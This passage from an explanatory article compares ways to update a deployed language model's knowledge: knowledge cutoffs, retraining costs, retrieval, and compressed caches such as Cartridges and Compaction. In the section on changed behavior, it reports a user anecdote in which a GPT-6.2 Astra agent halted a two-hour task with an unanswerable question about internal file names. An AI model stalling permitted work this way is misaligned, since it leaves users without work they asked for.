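# Updating a trained foundation model with new knowledge without full retraining: the options, their costs and their limits

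## Why a deployed model's knowledge goes out of date

A foundation model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a large model that its developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. It gets most of its knowledge from one expensive training run that lasts months, and that knowledge stops at roughly the date of the newest training text. Laws, software versions and medical advice keep changing after that date. Companies and researchers have several ways to update an old model without repeating the whole run, but they disagree about which ones work.

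### How a language model comes to know things

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Its weights (also called parameters) are billions of numbers that training adjusts. A computer combines the tokens of the input text with the weights in a long series of calculations to produce a probability for every token that could come next.

In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Suppose the text includes the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and "Canberra" is a single token. Early on, the model might give that token a probability p of 0.01. The training program scores the prediction with the loss, −ln p, which here is about 4.6. It then calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes those changes. The same fact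 appears in other words on thousands of other pages, and each page changes the weights a little more, so the model learns the fact without anyone entering it directly. By the end, p might be 0.9 and the loss about 0.1.

A model stores the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital as a tendency spread over many weights, not as a database row that an engineer could look up and correct. Those weights also help produce answers about other things, so changing them to update one fact can spoil others. How firmly a model holds a fact also depends on how often the fact appeared in training.

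Pre-training is followed by smaller training stages. Shankar's blog post *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (2026) describes two at the big laboratories: further training on "textbook quality" material in chosen fields, and then post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that reasons and uses tools. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) makes the same broad division. It lists web documents, code, images, audio and video as pre-training data, and worked instructions, human preferences and material for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, as post-training data. Fine-tuning is the general name for any further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

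After a developer deploys a model, the computers that run it read its weights but don't change them. A user's question goes into the context window, the text a model can read at once when it answers, and leaves no trace in the weights. Pages the model finds through web search likewise help only with that one answer, and as Jozefiak points out in *How stale is your AI?*, a new chat starts from the old knowledge. Developers have a reason to keep the weights fixed, since all users share them and a change made for one would reach everyone. Many business customers also want a model that doesn't change. OpenAI offers them "snapshots", versions they can lock in so that behavior remains consistent.

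### The gap between cutoff and release

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data includes little or no material. It always falls before the release date because the developer still has to finish pre-training, do post-training and test the model.

Jozefiak's table, which he last checked on 16 September 2026, has release dates and cutoffs for 20 models. It lists GPT-6 Astra with a release date of 3 September 2026 and a cutoff of 30 April, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page has the same cutoff. It lists Gemini 3.1 Pro with a release in February 2026 and a cutoff of January 2025, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page has the same dates. The Claude dates below are from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* and *Claude Opus 5* pages, and the cutoff of Gemini 3.8 Flash is from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) model card. The gaps between cutoff and release are counted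 from the end of the cutoff month.

| Model | Release | Published cutoff | Gap at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | January 2025 | 9 to 10 months |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | January 2025 | more than 12 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | May 2026 | under 2 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | June 2026 | 2 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | March 2026 (January 2025 in some subjects) | 5 months (19 in some subjects) |
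| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 4 months |

The two oldest Gemini models in the table share a cutoff although Google released them three months apart. According to Shankar, a laboratory's pre-training team spends months producing a base model, and other teams then build several releases on top of it, which would explain the shared cutoff. A new version therefore often has better reasoning but no newer knowledge.

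Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September and Haiku 5.5 in October (Anthropic, 2026). Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on 13 October, and Anthropic now markets Claude Fable 5.2 as its most capable general model for technical work. Temso, a company that sells brand tracking for chatbots, keeps a list of knowledge cutoffs. In its November 2026 edition, the latest published cutoffs were all in June 2026, for GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the three Claude 5.5 models.

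The gap also grows after release. Anthropic promises to keep Claude Opus 5 available until at least 24 July 2027, about fourteen months after its published cutoff, and Temso notes that some software still runs on GPT-4o, whose cutoff is October 2023. Outdated knowledge affects how models handle ordinary text as well as quizzes about the news. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on data from before 2023 predicted the nouns in 2024 Wikipedia articles up to 45% worse than those in older articles.

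### Why a published cutoff can mislead

Jozefiak's table lists no cutoff date for half of its models. He found none for any model from Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, though he warns that a blank doesn't prove the laboratory never published one. For example, his table gives no date for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Google DeepMind does.

A published cutoff date can mean different things. Anthropic publishes two dates for its models. The "training data cutoff" is the date of the newest training material, and the "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gives May 2025 as the reliable date and August 2025 as the training date. For Haiku 4.5, the gap is five months. Anthropic's comparison table gives February 2025 as the reliable date, and its *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as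 the end of the data. Jozefiak's table lists July, and a reader who took that as the reliable date would expect good coverage for five months longer than Anthropic states.

There are two dates because training data is thin for the last months before a cutoff. People keep writing about an event for years, so a training set that ends in August contains far more text about the previous summer than about that July. Coverage also varies by subject. Google DeepMind warns that Gemini 3.8 Flash has updated information in some domains, while in others its knowledge stops at January 2025. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Cheng, Marc Marone and colleagues, using Ai2's Olmo model, found that a model's claimed cutoff often doesn't match what it knows.

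In August 2026, Shankar used a quiz to measure when models' knowledge runs out. He collected dated facts from Wikipedia pages such as "2025 in the United States", asked each model what had happened on a given day, with eight possible answers, and plotted the error rate by date. A model that guesses at random gets seven in eight wrong, or 87.5%, so the error rate should be low while the model has relevant training data and climb towards 87.5% once the data run out.

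The rise is gradual because models can predict some events shortly after their data end, and their data contain little text about the last events before that point. Shankar therefore estimates the cutoff as the midpoint of the rise. For GPT-5.4, this estimate matched OpenAI's published date. For the GPT-5.6 family, he inferred that a base model was finished around late February 2026, which is consistent with the 16 February cutoff that Jozefiak lists for two of its members.

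Anthropic gives May 2026 for both of Claude Opus 5's cutoff dates, but in Shankar's quiz the model seemed to have no more knowledge than earlier Claude models with a January 2026 cutoff. He suspected that his questions were at fault, so he tried other kinds, including one on software package version numbers, and got the same result. He takes his curves to suggest that every Claude model in his test from Opus 4.7 onwards came from one pre-training run whose data end around late December 2025.

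Shankar calls everything in the post an estimate, says that some of his speculation may be totally incorrect, and notes how little public information there is to check it against. His dating of the training runs assumes that a base model's completion date closely tracks the dates of its data. If that's wrong, his results could be off by some constant amount. One smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, appeared to predict the future, which he attributes to its high error rate throughout at a low reasoning setting. These caveats don't explain the Opus 5 result, though. A constant error would shift the older Claude models by the same amount, so Opus 5 would still look no newer than they do. One guess is that Anthropic added the 2026 material in a later and smaller stage of training, with too little of it to show in a quiz. The test has only one author, but his findings are hard to reconcile with "reliable"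 knowledge through May.

A larger measurement exists for slightly older models. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, in *LLMLagBench*, wrote more than 1,700 questions about events in the news between January 2021 and October 2025, choosing only questions that nobody could have answered before the event. They score each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer and average the scores by month. Then an algorithm called PELT looks for the months where the level changes. It cuts the series into segments, measures how badly a constant level fits each one, and adds a fixed penalty for every cut:

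total cost = sum of the misfits of all segments + penalty × number of cuts

The algorithm picks the cuts with the lowest total, so a single bad month rarely counts as a cutoff but a lasting drop does.

Gemini 3 Pro's measured cutoff is December 2024, a month before the date Google gives. Its average score fell from 1.57 for events of November 2024 to 0.63 for December and 0.14 for January 2025. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell more slowly, from 1.50 for December 2024 to 1.09 for January 2025, 0.62 for February and 0.14 for May, the last month for which Anthropic calls the model's knowledge reliable. Its measured cutoff is January 2025, seven months before the end of its training data as stated by Anthropic.

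Many models' scores drop twice. Command A, from the company Cohere, averages 1.08 on events of 2022, 0.54 on 2023 and 0.15 on 2024. Pęzik and colleagues attribute such drops to the different phases of training, which add knowledge in different ways. A model can look current to users because it still gets some events right from the period between the two drops. The method can't detect a drop in weak models, whose scores are low throughout. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small model from Alibaba, scored no higher than 0.26 in any month.

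Asking the model itself is a poor substitute for either test. Pęzik and colleagues recorded the cutoffs that models gave for themselves, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer was September 2022, when Anthropic's date was April 2024. Such errors can come from the system prompt, the standing text that the developer puts before every conversation. GPT-5.4 was apparently repeating a wrong date from its own, according to users in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*. One participant got it to produce news from as late as June 2025 without a web search.

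### Three kinds of missing knowledge

Events after the cutoff are the obvious gap. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Claude Opus 5 has no training data about any of this, so Anthropic describes the episode in the system prompt, as Willison (2026) shows by quoting the passage. (The notice doesn't settle the dispute over Opus 5, since June falls after both January and May.)

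A model can also lack old knowledge that was rare in its training data or absent from it. A company's internal refund rules may be ten years old, but a later cutoff won't help if they never appeared in the training data. Rare public facts are a milder case, because a few mentions change the weights only slightly. Larger models hold more of these facts, enough that researchers use scores on niche questions to estimate a model's size, a technique Shankar mentions.

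Facts a model learned in training can also change. Until April 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors on screening, recommended routine mammograms every two years from the age of 50. It then lowered the starting age to 40.

Changed facts are the hardest to update, because the model has already learned the old answer. Suppose the recommended age for starting a routine scan drops from 50 to 40. A model's probabilities for the next token must add up to one, so if years of web pages repeating the old advice have led it to give "50" a probability of 0.95, "40" can't rise above 0.05 unless "50" falls. A fact about a new event usually has no old answer to displace. Other answers also depend on the old age, such as whether a patient of 43 is due for a scan, and an update that corrects the answer about the starting age may leave those unchanged. The model must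 also retain the old fact, since 50 is still the right answer to a question about the advice in 2018. Even a new model has this problem, because its training text will contain many years of the old recommendation and only a short period of the new one.

Users are also less likely to notice outdated information than missing information. A model with no information about an event may respond that it has none, but one with outdated information gives a fluent answer that used to be correct. Pęzik and colleagues warn that models may mix such outdated facts into their general reasoning when nobody knows or remembers the cutoff date.

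Any update that changes the weights also risks forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or ability caused by later training. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

A developer has six options when a model's knowledge goes out of date. It can train a new model, or it can leave the weights alone and supply the knowledge with each question, usually through retrieval, which finds relevant documents and places them in the prompt. It can use continued pre-training, which is more next-token training of the old model on new text, sometimes after rewriting that text to make it easier to learn from. It can train an adapter, a small part added to the model, while keeping the original weights fixed. It can use weight interpolation, which averages the weights of an older and a newer version, or knowledge editing, which changes the model's answer about one chosen fact. Customers often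 have fewer options than developers. For example, OpenAI doesn't support fine-tuning for GPT-6 Astra, so businesses that build on it have to supply new knowledge with the question or wait for the next release.

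## The case for training a new model

According to *From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026), developers conventionally replace an outdated model by training another from scratch on newer data, often with an improved design. The paper describes this practice as costly and slow, and proposes a way to train new facts into an existing model instead. It concedes that full retraining remains preferable for the largest models, because the proposed method might cost nearly as much at that size and a new run also lets the developer change the architecture, the layout of calculations inside the model.

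A developer with competitors needs a better model every so often, even if the current model's knowledge is not out of date. Newer knowledge is then part of an upgrade that the developer would have paid for anyway.

### Old and new text in one run

When developers train a new model, they shuffle text from all years together. If a change to the weights helps with a 2026 page but damages something the model learned from a 2018 page, training soon reaches more pages like the old one, which pushes the weights back. Training an existing model only on new text doesn't provide that correction.

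A new run also begins with random weights, so there are no old answers to replace. When an existing model is updated, its old answers can persist. Hou and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, write encyclopedia pages from memory, then used a Gemini model to rewrite them with different names, dates and numbers. They trained Qwen on the altered pages by several methods and asked it each question five times. The original answer came up at least once on 90% of questions before training, 47% after training with the weakest method and 24% after training with their own. They didn't retrain a model from scratch for comparison, so the experiment shows a weakness of updating but not how much better a new run would do.

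A new run could still get the answer wrong. In the earlier example of the scan, suppose that 95% of the pages have the old starting age, 50, and 5% have the new one, 40. If p is the probability the model gives to "50", and "40" gets the rest, the average loss on those pages is

−0.95 ln p − 0.05 ln(1 − p)

The training loss is lowest when the model gives the outdated answer a probability of p = 0.95. Even a perfectly trained new model would therefore favor that answer, unless something else in the text, such as a date, distinguishes it from the current one. But training a new model lets the developer control the mix of training data, by dropping outdated pages, repeating recent ones or attaching dates before the old pages affect the weights.

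### Better data, better design and a lower loss

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured how much training had improved between 2019 and 2025. Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the 2019 pair needs about 44 times as much computation as the 2025 pair.

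That is a good reason to want a new model, but a weaker reason to start from scratch. The larger of the two gains comes from better text, and an old model can also train further on that. The architecture is much harder to change after training. Its share of the gain may also be larger than these figures suggest, because Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model, a tiny amount by current standards. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements in method help little at small scale and more at large scale.

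OpenAI's own record is a stronger argument for a new base model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of its base models since GPT-3.5. He argues that the many techniques developers apply mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. The loss he reports is log-perplexity, the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. The tokens come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training.

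The evaluation group METR then fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token used to grow by about 2% a year and now grows by about 17%. A developer that kept adding facts to a base model from late 2025 would have a model with up-to-date knowledge that predicts text clearly worse than a new one. Loss also matters for the finished product, because it can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, as Anthropic's chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

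The same record also contains the best counterexample, a period of almost three years in which a developer could improve its product a great deal without a much better base model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model. Their losses were roughly equal, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

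Nobody knows whether the steep fall will last. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, which would make the fall a one-time recovery. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts that, but reports that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out text is small. If gw is right, the one-time gain is a reason to replace a base model that predates it, but not to train a new one every few months.

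### What one run costs

A simple rule gives the computation for a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from counting multiplications and additions. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter per token. Working backwards from the loss to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The rule leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those parameters count.

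Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

Converting this into money requires a chip's speed, the share of that speed that training uses, and the price of an hour on the chip. Denain and Wu (2026) give all three in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the costs of AI. Their reference chip, Nvidia's H800, can do 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second at its peak. They assume that pre-training uses 15% to 35% of that peak and that an hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3.00. At 25%, one chip does about 8.9 × 10^17 useful operations an hour, so the example takes about 810,000 chip-hours, or 34 days on a thousand chips.

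| Share of peak speed used | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $1.50 | 0.58 million | $0.9 million |
| 25% | $2.25 | 0.81 million | $1.8 million |
| 15% | $3.00 | 1.35 million | $4.0 million |

If 1% of the 15 trillion tokens in the middle row are new, training on them accounts for about $18,000 of the $1.8 million. A developer that wanted a new model anyway gets the knowledge as a by-product for that $18,000, while one that wanted only the knowledge has to pay for the whole run. In *TiC-LM*, Li and colleagues directly tested whether continued training of the old model can do as well for less money.

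Training costs rise quickly with model size because larger models usually train on more text as well. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the tokens, costs a hundred times as much to train, or about $180 million.

### What frontier developers spend

The most expensive single training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Dror Poleg's chart of the record cost, based on Epoch AI's estimates for hardware and energy, shows a roughly tenfold rise from GPT-4 in 2023 to July 2026, which is about a doubling every year. Epoch AI had earlier found faster growth, 2.4 times a year, across 45 frontier models. The estimates are uncertain and cover only some models, so a more expensive run may be missing from the chart.

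The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, only 9.6% of it on the final runs of models it released. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public. MiniMax spent $141 million over a year, 22.6% of it on final runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs. The rest paid for experiments, generating artificial training text, and models that the companies never released. The margins of error are wide, but all three companies spent most of the money on work other than final runs.

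These figures count post-training as part of the final run. A new base model needs its own post-training, because the old model's training as an assistant is stored in the old weights. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, since the model has to generate long answers before they can be scored, so each operation costs more.

Staff costs add to the cost of computation. Awesome Capital (2026), a blog, reproduces Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on computation for both training and serving customers. At Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, computation made up 57% to 70% of all spending, which leaves 30% to 43% for staff and everything else. Spending has since grown, and according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026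 alone.

Only part of this cost should be attributed to keeping a model up to date. A developer that reused last year's recipe on this year's text would pay for the final run but little of the experimentation, which serves to improve the model. Adding new knowledge this way therefore costs between a small fraction of one run, if the developer was going to train an upgraded model anyway, and the whole run if it wasn't. For a frontier model, a whole run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

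### Delay, new tests and changed behavior

Training a new model takes months, even for a laboratory with ample money. gw reports outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs, and post-training and testing follow. Laboratories can shorten the wait a little. Shankar writes that they may release a model built on a half-finished run once it outperforms the finished older model.

Even so, retraining more often only modestly reduces the age of a model's knowledge. Suppose a developer releases a newly trained model every six months, each with a knowledge cutoff four months before release, the same gap as GPT-6 Astra's. Each model's knowledge is four months old at release and ten months old just before the next release, an average of seven months. Retraining every three months doubles the number of runs the developer pays for but lowers the average only to five and a half months.

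A new base model also needs new safety tests. Any update to the weights calls for some retesting, but a more capable model may have dangerous skills that its predecessor lacked, so the old results are of little use. Laboratories could soon face formal limits as well. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal that they adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior has reached a given milestone. A finished run might then have to wait until the laboratory reaches that milestone. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries a limit on pre-training would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning. They might then keep their old base models for longer.

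Replacing a model can also disrupt users who built on the old one. A company may have spent months adjusting its prompts and checks to one model's behavior, and a replacement behaves differently even if it scores higher on benchmarks. Willison (2026) quotes a complaint by Theo Browne, who tried GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Two hours after he asked it to make a new level for the game *Outer Wilds*, the work stopped with a question he couldn't have answered, about which of two internal video file names a reviewing program should use. This is one user's anecdote, and the behavior may come from post-training rather than the new base model. But customers have to cope with it either way, which is why OpenAI's locked snapshots appeal to businesses.

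### Who can retrain

Very few organizations can retrain a frontier model. Epoch AI counts five laboratories at the frontier of AI computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computation in 2026. Many more companies could afford the $1.8 million run in the example above, but they would also need 15 trillion tokens of good text and a post-training team, and the resulting model would be small.

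A hospital or law firm that runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, can change the weights but usually can't repeat the training, because most developers of such models don't publish the training data. A business that uses a model through an API, a connection to the developer's computers, doesn't have the weights, so it gets a newly trained model only when the developer releases one.

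Hou and colleagues say retraining isn't an option for company-internal knowledge, customization for a particular task, or new facts that have to reach users quickly. The last case applies even to the richest laboratories. If a law changes this week, they need another way to answer questions about it until a new training run is finished.

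## The case for leaving the weights alone and supplying knowledge with the question

When a law changes, a company that uses retrieval can add the new text to its document store, and its chatbot can answer from it within minutes. An employee can later correct an error in the text, or delete the file if a court strikes the law down, which is much easier than removing a fact from the model's weights.

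When knowledge is supplied with the question, the answer can cite the passage it relies on, so a reader can check it. The software can also check a user's permissions before it searches, which keeps one client's files out of another client's answers. Facts stored in the weights can't be restricted this way, because all users share the same weights. Leaving the weights unchanged also means the model loses nothing it learned in training.

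In *Bring Your Own Knowledge*, a survey of ways to extend a model's knowledge, Wang, Stoll and colleagues (2025) compare retrieval with continued training and model editing on four practical criteria: handling large amounts of data, precise control, low computing requirements, and use with closed models. Only retrieval meets all four. They don't credit it with teaching a model a new language or adapting it to users' preferences, but neither task is about updating outdated facts. The last criterion is decisive for businesses that can't change their model's weights, such as those that build on GPT-6 Astra.

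### From a question to a passage

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) gives a question that no model could answer from older training data: which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November 2025? Suppose a financial company's document store includes that day's market report, which says it was gold.

Software splits the company's documents in advance into passages, or chunks. *Where Should a Document Live* (Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) uses chunks of 1,024 tokens. A second, smaller model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software stores these lists in an index, each with a link to its text.

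When the question arrives, the same small model turns it into a list of numbers q. The software compares q with the list d of each chunk:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. The software picks the k chunks with the highest scores, and Rakotonirina and colleagues tried values of k from 1 to 10.

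The market report should score well, but so will reports on gold prices from other days, which use almost the same words. Many systems therefore add an older method, such as BM25, that scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. The number "3,900" then helps pick out the right day. Finally, the software writes a prompt with the chosen chunks, the question and an instruction to answer from the chunks. With the report in its context window, the model gives "gold" a high probability as the next token.

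### When the model decides whether to search

In that example the software searches for every question. In chatbots with web search, the software usually searches only when the model writes a search request as part of its output. It then adds the results to the context window, and the model can answer, open a page or search again.

Letting the model decide when to search saves time and money on questions it can answer from memory, but fails if the model doesn't search when it should. Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested five commercial models on 200 questions from news stories of 17 and 18 November 2025 and 200 general-knowledge questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and on only 2 of the 200 general ones. Search raised accuracy on the news questions from 37% to 83% for GPT-5 mini and from 24% to 83% for Grok 4 Fast.

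Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions, although it got 38 of those right. It said it lacked the information for 90 of the others and answered the remaining 62 from memory. Its overall accuracy implies that about 20 of those 62 answers were wrong, and it could have guessed many of the correct ones because the questions were multiple-choice. Overconfidence therefore explains only some of the missed searches. In most of them, the model said it lacked the information when it could have looked it up.

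Models also did worse when a question gave no hint that it needed recent information. About 58% of the news questions contained such a hint, for example a year or the word "recent". Pathirage and Srijomkwan's score adds up the questions on which a model searched and answered correctly, subtracts most of those on which it didn't search, and divides by the total. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a hint but only 0.57 to 0.58 on those without. This is a problem when a fact has changed. Someone who asks at what age routine mammograms should start gives no hint that the advice has changed, and the model already has an old answer.

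All five models are now more than a year old, and the comparison between them is rough. Mistral Small received an instruction to search only when necessary, but a mistake in the test software left that instruction out for GPT-5 mini. Grok 4 Fast received it too and still searched, so the instruction can't fully explain the difference.

Models also make the opposite mistake of searching when a search can't help, such as when a question has no known answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these extra searches cost money and that irrelevant results can lead a model to attempt an answer when it should have abstained.

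### Reading a document once

Retrieval also has a running cost, because the model has to process the passages again for every question. If thousands of employees ask about the same handbook, the company pays to process it thousands of times, unless it stores the results of the first pass.

Most language models consist of a stack of layers. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. To process the newest token, it compares that token's query q with the key k of every token so far, and uses the results to take a weighted average of the values v:

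weight of token j = exp(q · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q · k_m)

output = Σ_j (weight of token j) × v_j

This operation is called attention. (The full formula also divides each q · k by a constant.) The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change when new tokens arrive, so the software can keep them in a key-value cache. If the handbook is already cached, the model can start on the question immediately.

The trouble is the size of the cache. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (Zweiger, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-4B stores 73,728 numbers per token. At two bytes each, a document of 100,000 tokens takes up about 15 gigabytes, while its text takes up less than one megabyte. Large caches leave little memory on a chip for serving other users. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the peak output of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model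 on one chip fell by a factor of 77 when the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens. Both papers describe ways to replace the full cache with a much shorter one.

#### Cartridges

Eyuboglu and colleagues train the short cache and call it a Cartridge. They start with the keys and values of the document's first tokens, for example the first 2,048, and train these while keeping the model's weights fixed. In their simplest version, they trained the cache to predict the document's text. The model could then recite the document almost perfectly but did badly on other kinds of questions.

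They therefore had the model write its own practice material. It reads a piece of the document, writes a question or request about it, and then writes a reply with the piece still in view. Training compares two versions of the model on every token of these conversations. The teacher has the piece of the document, c, in its prompt. The student has only the Cartridge, Z. Training looks for the Z that minimizes

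Σ_x Σ_i D_KL( P(· | c, x_<i) ‖ P_Z(· | x_<i) )

Here x is a practice conversation, x_<i is the part of it before token i, and P and P_Z are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to every possible next token. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

D_KL(P ‖ P_Z) = Σ_v P(v) ln( P(v) / P_Z(v) )

The sum runs over all tokens v. Suppose the teacher gives "gold" a probability of 0.9 and "silver" 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The training pushes the model with the Cartridge to respond as the same model would with the document in its prompt. Training one model to match another's probabilities is called distillation.

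In tests by Eyuboglu and colleagues, Cartridges on average matched the quality of supplying the full document while using 38.6 times less memory. They also work for documents that don't fit in the context window. The researchers made one from a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers, for a model with a 128,000-token context window. The model translated about as well with the Cartridge as with a 60,000-token version of the book shortened by hand.

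Training one Cartridge for a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 30 minutes on eight chips, which costs $6 to $12 at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. That is cheap for a handbook that thousands of people use but expensive for a news story that one person asks about. Correcting the document also requires retraining the Cartridge, and a Cartridge works only with the model it was trained for. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends the method to large document collections.

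#### Compaction

Zweiger and colleagues compute the smaller cache without training it. Their software has the model repeat the document and records the query vectors this produces, as a sample of those that later questions might produce. It then keeps a small share of the original keys, such as those that received the most attention.

Deleting the rest would make the document count for too little. Suppose the cache has 1,000 document tokens and 10 question tokens, and exp(q · k) is 1 for all of them. The document gets 1,000/1,010 of the attention, or 99%. If the software keeps only 20 of the document's tokens, that share drops to 20/30, or 67%. The software therefore gives each key it keeps a multiplier w, chosen so that for the sampled queries

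Σ_(all keys) exp(q · k_j) ≈ Σ_(kept keys) w_j exp(q · k_j)

In the example, a multiplier of 50 on each of the 20 keys restores the document's share to 99%. The software then computes new values for the kept keys so that the weighted average is also close to the original. Both steps are least-squares problems, which a computer solves in seconds. Sampling the queries and choosing the keys take longer. For a 60,000-token set of patient records, the fastest version takes about 15 seconds on one chip and the most accurate takes about 12 minutes.

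On questions about research papers, Qwen3-4B scored 0.444 with the full cache, 0.416 with 5% of it, 0.338 with 1%, and 0.104 without the paper. With a written summary about 5% as long as the paper, it scored 0.219. Cartridges still did better on patient records at a hundredth of the original size, which Zweiger and colleagues attribute to the wider range of caches that training can find. *The KV-Surgeon* (2026) describes a newer way to choose which cache entries to delete, based on how well the remaining entries can compensate.

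Compacted caches are harder to combine than Cartridges. Rakotonirina and colleagues retrieved between one and ten chunks per question and joined the caches of the documents they came from. On technical support questions, the score with Compaction fell from 65.4 to 26.4 as the number of chunks rose, while the score with Cartridges stayed at about 71. But Cartridges lowered the model's scores on unrelated tests by 6% while loaded. Removing them restores the model's original performance because the weights are unchanged.

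### When the search misses something

A model can't use a passage that the search doesn't find. Part of the problem is mathematical. If each embedding had only one number, documents would be points on a line. With three contracts at positions 1, 2 and 3, a search that returned the two closest to the question could never return the first and third. Real embeddings have many more numbers, which allow many more combinations. But *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that for embeddings of any fixed length, there are collections in which some combinations of documents are ones no search can return together. The proof covers systems with one embedding per document, and it doesn't identify in advance which combinations will fail.

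This especially affects questions that depend on many documents. "Which of our suppliers changed their refund rules this year?" may need a passage from each of 40 contracts, and a system that returns ten chunks can't supply them all. Developers can retrieve more chunks or let the model search repeatedly. Cartridges can also help when the documents are known in advance. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined the Cartridges of two companies' annual reports, and the model handled questions about both companies better than with either Cartridge alone.

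Retrieving more text can also make answers less accurate, however. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, questions about a list of 455 numbered statements in which later statements replaced earlier ones. When they increased the retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens, accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, even though the text included the correct statement every time.

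### When the page and the model disagree

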